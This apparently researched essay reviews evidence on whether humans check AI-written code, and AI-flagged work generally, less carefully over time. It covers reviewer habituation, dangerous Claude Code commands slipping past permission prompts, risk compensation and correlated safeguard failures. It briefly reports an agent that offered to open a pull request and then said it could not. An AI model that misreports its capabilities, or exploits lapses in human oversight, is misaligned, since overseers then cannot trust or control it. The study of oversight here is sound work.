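| Less | Same | They saved effort without missing more |
| Less | Fewer | They searched less |
| Same | Fewer | They looked mainly where the AI had commented, or took in less of what they read |

Even when the AI's comments are hidden, a reviewer may read less carefully because she knows an AI will check the same code. The trial therefore also needs a group that has no AI review and knows it. This group should consist of whole teams that work without the AI for several weeks, since people may carry habits from one pull request to the next. In the other teams, researchers should wait until the author has submitted the code before randomly choosing whether to hide the comments, so that authors can't write differently for the two groups.

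To distinguish loafing from rational reliance and over-trust, the company could also give some reviewers the AI's true error rate and tell others that someone will check their individual results.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than that of Tufano and colleagues, which had about 96 planted defects per condition. Each group would need about 390 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of defects found, and more if several were in the same pull request. Meta's engineers submit tens of thousands of pull requests a day, and its trial of AI-written fixes shows that a company can randomise what reviewers see and record how long they spend looking.

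## Do reviewers of agent-written code check less as they gain experience?

When a coding agent submits a pull request, a human checks the AI's work. A reviewer who sees the same agent's work for months learns how good it is, but she may also get into the habit of approving it. Either could make her approve more and comment less, although only the habit would be concerning.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. They submitted 11,429 reviews in total, with a median of 17 each. The table compares the earliest tenth of their reviews with the latest tenth.

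| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change. The median time between the opening of a pull request and the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

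Reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. It was even lower in July, but that month had only 207 reviews. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller either.

Yu and colleagues considered three explanations: reviewers had learned that the agents' code was good, they had too much to review, or habit had made them look less closely. They favoured habit, made worse by a growing workload, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argued that reviewers who had only learned to trust the code would approve more of it but still inspect it just as closely.

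### Habit or learning?

That argument is mistaken, because Lijo's formula shows that a reviewer who rightly believes errors have become rarer should check less. Even if she still read every line, she would write fewer comments because she would find less to comment on.

The fall in comments adds little to the evidence from approvals. Suppose approvals never include inline comments and all other reviews average 1.4. The first tenth of reviews would then average 0.721 × 1.4 = 1.01 comments and the last tenth 0.576 × 1.4 = 0.81, close to the measured 0.79. This calculation is rough because some approvals do include comments, but it suggests that reviewers who still had objections wrote about as many comments as before. It would also explain why comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most, a pattern that Yu and colleagues treat as a sign of declining effort.

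A second analysis of the same 400 reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), supports this reading. It examined about 10,000 of their inline comments. The average comment had 17.6 words in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest. Later comments were about as varied in vocabulary, mentioned specific pieces of code about as often, and were about as likely to ask a question or request a particular change. Each reviewer's comments became less similar to her earlier ones, but this could simply be because she was reviewing different code.

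The approval rate is also hard to interpret because one pull request can receive several reviews. If a reviewer comments twice before approving, one in three of her reviews is an approval, but the share is one in two if the agent fixes everything after her first comment. Her approval rate can therefore rise because agents respond better to comments, even if she reads the code as carefully as before.

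Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during 2025. They tried to rule out a general change over time by estimating the effects of experience and calendar date separately for each reviewer, and found that experience mattered more. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two effects reliably.

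Experience could also improve the code that agents write. A developer who reviews an agent's work may have requested it, and with practice she may write clearer instructions and choose tasks that the agent handles well. She would then approve more of its code because the code was better. If developers gave agents the easier tasks and kept the harder ones, this might also help explain why approval of human-written code fell.

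The results for individual agents are inconclusive. The approval rate for code from GitHub's Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points between the first and second halves of people's reviews. The changes for the other three agents with enough data ranged from a rise of 3.8 points to a fall of 1.4, and all three could be due to chance. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rose by about nine points each for Copilot, Devin and Codex. These people might have become less careful with all agents, or better at using them.

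### When the right answer is known

A test with known errors avoids the problem of changes in code quality. Anthropic ran one on the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, which ask users to approve a command before it runs. According to Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

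People in this test became worse at catching dangerous commands as they approved more commands. Safer commands cannot explain the decline, since every command they were supposed to catch was dangerous. But the cause could be fatigue or the rarity of dangerous commands rather than habit. The decline also happened within single sessions, and a permission prompt takes much less reading than a pull request, so the result may not apply to reviewers who work with an agent for months.

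The test is better evidence than the overall approval rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many click through by reflex. But most commands are probably safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

Experienced users may also supervise differently rather than less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. But an Anthropic study republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to approve fewer individual steps and intervene when something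 looks wrong, so approval counts alone would not show this change.

### How closely do people read code labelled as AI-written?

Reviewers do not seem to be careless with AI-written code at first. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled seven segments as the work of a fictional AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Only half of the participants saw the label on any given segment.

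People looked at the same code for longer when it had the label. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a complex 25-line segment and about five seconds (a third) longer on a difficult six-line one, but the difference was negligible for the simplest segments. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped between points in the code. People who skim tend to make longer jumps, so Khojah and colleagues use jump length as a measure of thoroughness. They conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

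The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of them participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. Participants may have spent some of that time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them said they used. The experiment lasted only an hour, so it cannot show what happens after months of working with an agent.

If reviewers are especially cautious about AI-written code at first, they could relax with experience and still read it as carefully as a colleague's. In the GitHub data, however, the approval rate for agent-written code rose above the rate for human-written code. Reviewers approved agent-written code less often in January, but about ten percentage points more often by June.

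People reportedly go through 11.8% more review rounds on AI-generated code, which also seems to suggest extra care, but the difference is small. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, their survey of 239 practitioners. It comes from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, in which Zhong and colleagues counted the comments in conversations about particular pieces of code. Conversations that a human reviewer began about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase is only about a fifth of a comment.

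This count includes the author's replies, and for agent-written code many of those came from the agent. In a 16-turn exchange that Zhong and colleagues describe, the reviewer spent much of the conversation dealing with an agent that had offered to create a separate pull request and then said it could not. Such exchanges take up a reviewer's time, but they are not evidence that she inspected the code more closely. Only 6,519 of the conversations, about 2%, were human reviews of agent-written code, and the 11.8% figure does not measure how reviewing changed with experience.

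### Fewer comments on larger pull requests

If reviewers have become less careful because they trust AI, the number of comments should drop mainly on AI-written code, but if they just have more code to read, it should drop on all code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (October 2026) compared these explanations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which covers 2,135 open-source repositories from organisations that develop AI.

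By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 1.44 comments per thousand changed lines on AI-assisted pull requests and 1.82 on others. These rates were 36% and 46% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with no detected AI use. Both percentages use the same baseline, so they are not evidence that comments on AI-assisted code fell faster. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the rate fell by about a third in both groups.

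The table also gives the average length of a pull request and the number of comments on each, calculated from the study's monthly totals. It excludes accounts that submit very large numbers of pull requests.

| Pull requests | Period | Reviewed by a person | Lines per reviewed pull request | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per reviewed pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | Early 2024 | 77% | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
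| | October 2025 | 82% | 466 | 2.86 | 1.33 |
| | June 2026 | 79% | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| AI-assisted | October 2025 | 71% | 492 | 2.19 | 1.08 |
| | June 2026 | 71% | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

Reviewers wrote about as many comments on each AI-assisted pull request in June 2026 as in October 2025. Comments per line fell because the pull requests became longer. On other pull requests, reviewers wrote fewer comments, but much of the decline in comments per line still came from longer pull requests.

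A steady number of comments does not prove that reviewers were equally careful. If the extra lines contained as many problems as the rest, a reviewer who read them all closely should have written more comments. But the averages include very large pull requests and automatically generated files, which reviewers may have little reason to read.

The fall in both groups suggests that the volume of code matters as well as trust in AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by 183%. Trust could still be a factor in both groups, however. Many AI tools leave no trace in a pull request, so the group with no detected AI use probably contains a lot of AI-written code, and some reviewers may have recognised or suspected it.

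Human review fell most for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. The June figure was 44% in repositories that were active throughout, which suggests that much of the fall came from changes in the mix of projects studied. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by their output, not by whether they used AI.

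### Too much to read

Workload alone can produce most of the pattern that Yu and colleagues found. Suppose a reviewer has five hours a week, each pull request contains one fault, and a fault takes ten minutes to find on average. With ten pull requests, she can spend 30 minutes on each and, by Lijo's formula, finds 95% of the faults. With 20, she has 15 minutes for each and finds 78%. She now approves more pull requests without comment, although her opinion of the author has not changed. She finds more faults, about 15.5 a week instead of 9.5, but misses about 4.5 instead of 0.5.

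Pull requests will wait longer if they arrive faster than a reviewer can review them. The rise in waiting times from 3.9 to 13.5 hours therefore fits a growing workload better than trust or habit, either of which should make reviews faster. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers left pull requests waiting longer but spent less time reading them. This is plausible, but they did not measure reading time or account for how many pull requests each reviewer had to handle, and reviewers may have had more to do as they gained experience.

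Developers report this kind of pressure. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% said they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted more often since the arrival of AI-assisted coding, while 19% said this happened less often. More also felt pressure to review faster (42% against 13%) and found code review more mentally draining (56% against 24%). Because people rarely notice their own loafing, reviewers who know they are falling short of their own standards are more likely to be overloaded than loafing.

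AI-written code can also take more work to check. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes reviewers' time and expertise as a limited shared resource, which contributors use up when they submit code without verifying it. Such code can look correct at a glance, so a hurried reviewer may miss its defects. Some of the developers that Newman and colleagues interviewed used to read a trusted teammate's code less closely, but no longer could because they did not know how much of it the teammate had checked.

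The fall in approvals of human-written code counts against a simple workload explanation, because a reviewer who is short of time should approve more of everyone's code. But she might save her time for colleagues who can learn from her comments. The pull requests that people still wrote themselves may also have been harder.

Diffusion of responsibility predicts a similar pattern if more people or tools become available to check the code. When a project adds reviewers, automated tests or an AI reviewer, each person may leave a pull request for somebody else, so it waits longer. People in the seizure experiment likewise responded more slowly when they thought others were listening. Those who do review the pull request may also loaf, because they expect the other checks to catch what they miss.

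Yu and colleagues included only reviews that people submitted, so they could not see when someone left a pull request for others to review. This could be common, since Duma and colleagues found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub had no recorded review.

| Explanation | Approvals | Comments per review | Waiting time | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that the code is good | Up | Down | Shorter or unchanged | Merged code has no more defects than before |
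| Habit | Up | Down | Shorter or unchanged | Reviewers miss more defects even when they have plenty of time |
| Workload | Up | Down | Longer | The same reviewer catches more in quiet weeks |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Up | Down | Longer | The same reviewer checks more when nobody else will |

Defects found after merging would provide the clearest test, as *Beyond Lexical Metrics* also points out. If experienced reviewers approve more because agents have improved, the code they merge should not contain more defects than the code they merged as beginners. If it does, researchers would still need to know how much each reviewer had to read and who else was checking before attributing the increase to habit.

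## Do authors take less care when they expect an AI to catch their mistakes?

A programmer who expects an AI reviewer to find her bugs may spend less time looking for them herself before the review. The AI would then catch more bugs partly because she had left more in her code. This would be risk compensation, which means taking less care because a safeguard has reduced the expected harm from a mistake. In the inspection experiments by Cymek and Bertović, people who expected a second inspector did not slacken, but they were looking for other people's mistakes rather than trying to avoid their own.

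### Do drivers take more risks in safer cars?

The best-known claims about risk compensation concern cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist Sam Peltzman found that these rules had not reduced deaths. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". A driver who is more likely to survive a crash has less to lose by driving fast, but pedestrians and cyclists don't get that protection. Peltzman concluded that additional deaths among people outside cars had offset the benefit to those inside.

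Other researchers disputed how much of the safety benefit drivers had offset by taking more risks. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited studies in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some risk compensation, but much less than the safety gains from engineering. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no risk compensation.

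Seat-belt laws provide a better test, because US states introduced them at different times. A belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise after a law takes effect. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from 1983 to 1997 and found no significant increase in these deaths. Some earlier studies had found an increase, which they explained by noting that people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts don't make anyone drive worse. Studies of AI reviewers face the same problem, because projects that receive a lot of faulty code have more reason to adopt an AI reviewer.

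In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022), Anderson, Liang and Sabia extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no increase in deaths outside the car. When Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to populous states, most analyses showed a rise in deaths outside the car after states moved from weaker to stricter enforcement. Some drivers may therefore have become less careful, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

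The evidence on other safety features is more favourable to Peltzman. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips, but they did not measure speed. Only 16 accidents in their sample caused an evident injury or worse, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, though racing drivers have far more to gain from speed than commuters do.

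Systems that warn drivers of mistakes are closer to an AI reviewer. iHLS's *Not All Driver Assistance Systems Improve Behavior Equally, Study Finds* describes a study in which drivers with lane-departure and forward-collision warnings sped 5.3% more often than drivers without them, while drivers with blind-spot detection sped 9.3% less often. Both gaps widened with each month of use, which suggests the systems changed how people drove, although people who buy different features may also drive differently anyway. The researchers think lane-departure and collision warnings encourage automatic reactions because they demand immediate action.

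### How much care is worth an author's time?

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when a checker makes finished work safer and when it only saves the author time. Suppose an author spends *e* minutes on care, such as rereading her work, and the chance that it still contains an error is

*p* = *p*₀ exp(−*e*/*k*)

where *p*₀ is the error rate if she takes no care and *k* measures how slowly care reduces it. An escaped error costs her *L* minutes. A checker catches a share *m* of errors, and each caught error costs her *r* minutes, for instance to fix it. An error therefore costs her (1 − *m*)*L* + *mr* minutes on average.

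Another minute of care lowers the error rate by *p*/*k*. As with checking in Lijo's formula, she should stop when that saves less than a minute, which happens when the error rate reaches

*p* = *k*/((1 − *m*)*L* + *mr*)

The table uses *k* = 5, *L* = 600 and *p*₀ = 20%. In every row with a checker, the checker actually catches 90% of errors.

| Situation | Minutes of care | Work with an error before the check | Work with an escaped error |
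|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 15.9 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Being caught costs nothing | 4.4 | 8.3% | 0.83% |
| Being caught costs 30 minutes | 6.2 | 5.7% | 0.57% |
| Being caught costs 600 minutes | 15.9 | 0.83% | 0.08% |
| Being caught costs nothing, and the author believes the checker catches 95% | 0.9 | 16.7% | 1.7% |

If the author faces no penalty for being caught, she makes ten times as many errors and the checker removes nine tenths of them, so as many errors escape as before. The checker still saves her 11.5 minutes of care on each piece of work. But it would disappoint anyone who installed it to reduce escaped errors, even though its records would show it catching many more errors than used to escape.

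The checker makes the finished work safer only if the author loses something when she is caught. If she loses 30 minutes each time, escaped errors fall by about a third. They fall by the full 90% if she takes as much care as she did without a checker, which she does only if being caught is as bad for her as letting an error escape.

The last row shows how a checker could make things worse. An author who believes it catches 95% of errors, when it catches 90%, lets through twice as many errors as she would with no checker. This slight over-trust does more harm here than a correct belief about a free checker.

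The exact cancellation in the second row depends on the assumed curve. If the error rate instead fell in inverse proportion to the time spent on care, the author would still take less care with a checker, but escaped errors would fall by about two thirds, even if the author faced no penalty for caught errors. Under the original curve, improving the checker would also reduce escaped errors once it caught more than about 96% of errors, because the author would already have stopped taking care.

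In real code review, *r* is rarely zero, since the author has to read the comment and change the code. AI tools that both find the problem and write the fix could bring it close to zero. This would save programmers time but also remove one reason to get the code right before submitting it. If escaped errors mostly harm users or colleagues, the author may care more about the time she spends fixing caught errors than about the errors that escape.

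### What changed after GitHub launched its AI reviewer?

GitHub released a public preview of Copilot's AI reviewer in February 2025. Xu and colleagues used the launch as a natural experiment to study maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They compared 689 maintainers who began using the reviewer with 1,902 who did not, in data from March 2024 to February 2026. The researchers did not assign maintainers to either group.

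| After a maintainer adopted the AI reviewer | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests the maintainer reviewed | +10% |
| – submitted by people | +8% |
| – submitted by bots | +5% |
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Lines added per human pull request | −14% |
| Files changed per human pull request | −34% |
| Lines added per bot pull request | +4% |

The increase in human pull requests came mainly from a surge in the first month. The number then returned to its earlier level and eventually fell below the comparison group's, while bot pull requests kept increasing. Most of the bots followed fixed rules, and accounts that Xu and colleagues classed as AI agents submitted only 1.7% of all pull requests. A rule-based bot works the same way whether or not its code will be reviewed, so only the human pull requests could show risk compensation.

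The results don't measure how carefully people wrote their code or how many defects it had when they submitted it. Authors may have made smaller pull requests because they were taking more care, since a small change is easier to check, or they may have split the same work into more pieces to get quick feedback on each. The increase in comments might mean that the code had more mistakes, but some may have been Copilot's own.

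Xu and colleagues suggest that merging can serve as a proxy for quality. At any given time, an open pull request from a human was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, while one from a bot was about 21% less likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it. But a maintainer may merge code sooner because a favourable AI review reassured her, even if the code is no better. To detect risk compensation, researchers would have to count the defects in the original submissions, before authors responded to any comments.

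It is also uncertain how much of the change the AI reviewer caused. Maintainers chose whether and when to use GitHub's tool. They could first use it only when they had a pull request to review, which is more likely in a busy month, so a surge followed by a decline could partly reflect a busy period ending. Xu and colleagues left out each maintainer's first pull request with a Copilot review to reduce this problem, but that would not remove it if the busy period included several pull requests.

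Agarwal and colleagues analysed practitioners' opinions on code review and found disagreement about how automated review affects code quality and security. Some practitioners argue that automated reviews miss what matters and add noise. Programmers who share that opinion of their own AI reviewer have little reason to write less carefully because of it.

### Do people make more mistakes when software is checking?

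A direct test would tell some authors that an AI will check their work and others that nobody will, then compare the work before any check. Published tests like this are hard to find for either AI reviewers or security scanners. Xu and colleagues cite Kinch (2024) and Spiliotopoulou and colleagues (2026) as evidence that even positive AI feedback can reduce effort and motivation. But that is a response to feedback already received, whereas risk compensation would begin before any feedback.

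Experiments with older software come closer. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, studied 33 undergraduates who proofread a one-page business letter in Microsoft Word, about half of them with its spelling and grammar checker switched on. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported the average number of errors they made:

| Students' verbal test scores | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
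| Higher | 5 | 16 |
| Lower | 12.3 | 17 |

The strongest writers lost nearly all their advantage. Galletta blamed users' behaviour rather than the software, and said some people had come to trust it too much. But the letter contained mistakes the software missed and correct phrases it flagged, so the test was hard on anyone who followed the software. The students were also correcting someone else's letter, so they may have relied too much on the underlining without being any less careful in their own writing.

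*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence on both kinds of mistake. The researchers asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to enter prescriptions for nine hypothetical patients each. Every patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. For a third of the patients, the prescribing software gave no alerts. For another third it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, and for the rest it missed that medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told them to always check the drug reference.

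| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicines the students missed | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Students' own errors, such as entering a wrong dose | 137 | 86 | 91 |

Students missed far more dangerous medicines when they expected an alert and none appeared. Whenever the system failed to flag a dangerous medicine, it also gave a false alarm about another one in the same list, which may explain part of the increase. A student who noticed that each list contained one problem could have dealt with the flagged medicine and stopped looking.

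The students' own errors are better evidence of how much care they took as authors. Most were slips in copying the prescriptions, which the experiment had not planted. Students made about a third fewer of these slips with alerts than without, although the alert conditions covered slightly more prescribing tasks. If the software's checks had made them careless, they should have made more. Lyell and colleagues did not test whether the difference could be due to chance, and students without alerts may have made more slips because they were busy looking up dangerous combinations. Still, the result does not support the idea that an automated check makes people sloppier in everything they do. The students seem to have relied on the software mainly for the job they thought it was doing.

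### Programmers who rely on tests

Automated tests give programmers an easy way to find mistakes after making them. In Cleanroom, a method developed at IBM, programmers may not run their own code. They must read it, discuss it and reason about whether it is correct before handing it to independent testers. The method's developers hoped this would stop programmers from assuming testing would find their mistakes.

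*Cleanroom software development* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1986) compared ten student teams that used the Cleanroom method with five that could run and debug their code. Most teams had three members, and all had six weeks to build the same email system. An independent tester examined each team's work at several stages, so programmers in both groups knew someone else would test it.

The Cleanroom teams delivered more complete systems. Their systems also passed a higher share of the final tests when the researchers counted repeated failures only once, but when they counted every failure, the difference could have been due to chance. All ten Cleanroom teams made every planned delivery, compared with two of the other five teams.

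These results suggest that programmers can take more care when they have no quick way to find their mistakes. But the Cleanroom teams also used systematic methods to read code, which may work well however motivated the reader is. The two groups took the course in different years, and one of the five comparison teams had only one member. Cleanroom also never became standard practice. The University of St Andrews' *Cleanroom experience* notes no recent reports of its use, and says that most reports of its success in industry came from the people who developed the method.

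Programming courses now usually give students an autograder, software that tests their code and reports a score. According to *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020), students often run it after every change. This helps them make progress where they would otherwise get stuck, but it may also make them dependent on the autograder. Some courses therefore limit the number of attempts. *Immediate and Scheduled Feedback* (2022) reports that teachers have not agreed on how to give such feedback without encouraging over-reliance.

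Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*, tried penalizing students for failed checks. In their software engineering course at the University of British Columbia, pairs of students could submit code repeatedly. From January 2020, a pair whose score fell from one submission to the next permanently lost half that drop from its final grade. A fall from 89% to 87%, for example, capped the grade at 99%. The researchers forgave each pair's worst drop.

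| | Autumn 2019, no penalty (163 pairs) | Early 2020, penalty (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions per pair | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2% |
| Pairs whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Average grade | 92% | 82% |

About two thirds of the students who answered a survey said they had become more cautious, and a third said they had tested their own code more. The model of an author's care predicts this when being caught has worse consequences. The course had also dropped a rule that made students wait 12 hours between grades, which on its own should have encouraged them to submit more often.

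The comparison has several weaknesses. The students were different in the two terms, and the second group received some basic tests to run before submitting. The researchers also had to count every piece of code that students saved to the shared repository in 2019 as a submission, including unfinished work. The penalty gave students a reason to keep unfinished code elsewhere, so the number of submissions could have fallen even if students took no more care. The penalty also applied only when a score fell, so a pair could submit a first version full of faults without being penalized.

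The penalty also made some students too cautious. Twelve groups said they had stopped at 90% to 95% because trying for a perfect score was not worth the risk, even though their first drop would have carried no penalty. Another group hesitated so long that it missed the deadline and failed the assignment.

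## Does a person with an AI checker still catch more than a person alone?

A less careful second check does harm only if more errors get through overall. In the circuit-board experiment, people who worked after the robot found a smaller share of the defects it had missed than people working alone did. But the robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects (94.8%), and its partners found 66% of the rest. If they left its correct marks in place, the pairs missed about 1.8% of all defects.

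| Who inspected | Share of all defects missed |
|---|---|
| A person alone | about 20% |
| The robot alone | 5.2% |
| The robot and a partner who found 66% of its misses, as measured | 1.8% |
| The robot and a partner who found 85% of its misses, like the solo group | 0.8% |

Inattention by the robot's human partners more than doubled the number of missed defects, but the pair still missed less than a tenth as many as a person alone. Most of that advantage came from the robot, which alone would have caught more defects than the average participant. In the last quarter, the robot marked only 19 of 24 defects, roughly matching the rate of about 80% for a person alone, but the pair caught 93%.

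These figures depend heavily on people leaving the robot's correct marks alone. Participants in *Lean back or lean in?* could delete the robot's marks, but the study's measures did not include deletions. If people had wrongly deleted one correct mark in ten, the pair would have missed about 11% of the defects, far more than it lost through inattention.

People sometimes make poor use of a good machine's answers. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written clinical cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors with conventional resources scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little. Sánchez suggests that judging a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, whereas a mark on an image shows where to look.

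### When does the gain disappear?

Suppose a person working alone finds a share *h* of errors and a machine finds a share *m*. With the machine, the person finds a share *c* of the errors it missed. If she accepts all its correct findings, the pair finds

*m* + (1 − *m*)*c*

This is more than she would find alone only if *c* is greater than (*h* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

If a machine finds 30% of errors and a person finds 80% alone, the break-even point is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. If her detection rate falls to 70% because she relies on the machine, the pair finds 79%, slightly less than she finds alone. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the quality of the machine.

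| Share of errors the machine finds | Share of its misses the person must find to match her solo 80% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 80% or more | None |

Even a small loss of care can therefore outweigh what a weak checker catches. The collective effort model predicts that people will relax less beside a weak partner. This offers some protection, but only if they know the checker is weak, so the risk is greatest when people believe a poor checker is good.

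In Tufano's code-review experiment, developers given ChatGPT's review found about one in seven of the planted problems it had missed, which is roughly what they needed to match developers working alone.

Even a large drop in human detection can be worth accepting if the AI is good enough. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers working alone found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed, and AI support cut that to 39%. If a reader alone finds 71% of all cancers, an AI that finds more than about 52% would make up for that drop.

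In most trials that directly compare the two, a person with AI catches more than a person alone. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of colonoscopy in which software flagged possible growths during the examination. In one trial, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In the other, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The gain in the first trial came mostly from small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports a similar comparison from Korea's breast screening programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and the share of women they called back for further tests did not change significantly.

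### Errors that both overlook

Adding a checker helps most when it catches errors that the person would miss. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70%. Together they would miss 6% if their mistakes were unrelated. If the AI identifies only hazards that the researcher also identifies, the pair misses 20%, the same as the researcher alone.

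Most real cases lie somewhere between these figures. If *r* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, the share of errors that both miss is

(1 − *h*)(1 − *m*) + *r*√(*h*(1 − *h*)*m*(1 − *m*))

With the same 80% and 70%, a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the share from 6% to 11.5%.

The error from assuming that safeguards fail independently grows with the number of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers AI safety techniques that each fail 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, five such techniques would all fail in one case in ten billion. But if all five fail for the same reason in one case in 1,000, the rate of joint failure is at least one in 1,000.

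Breast screening in Norway provides some evidence that AI and radiologists miss some of the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that the newer version of an AI model gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after radiologists found nothing at the last one. The older version's figures were 87.1% and 45.0%. The update therefore improved the model as a replacement for a radiologist but added almost nothing to its value as a second checker.

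Suppose radiologists find 74% of cancers, and the AI flags the cancers they find and the cancers they miss at the Norwegian rates. The AI then flags about 81% of all cancers. If its misses were unrelated to the radiologists' misses, the two together would overlook 5% of cancers, but at these rates they overlook 14%. Some interval cancers were probably too small to see at the time of screening, or had not yet developed, so a weakness shared by people and software doesn't explain the whole gap.

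A person can also create shared misses by looking only at what the machine flags. If the machine finds 30% of errors and she examines only what it flags, the pair finds at most 30%, although she would have found 80% alone. These shared misses can appear even if the two would have missed quite different errors working separately.

But spending less time where a machine has found nothing is not always harmful. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in PRAIM, a large study of German breast screening, radiologists spent 43% less time on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. PRAIM did not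 assign women to AI at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Better evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The counts in the table come from an earlier analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

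| | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of these and interval cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
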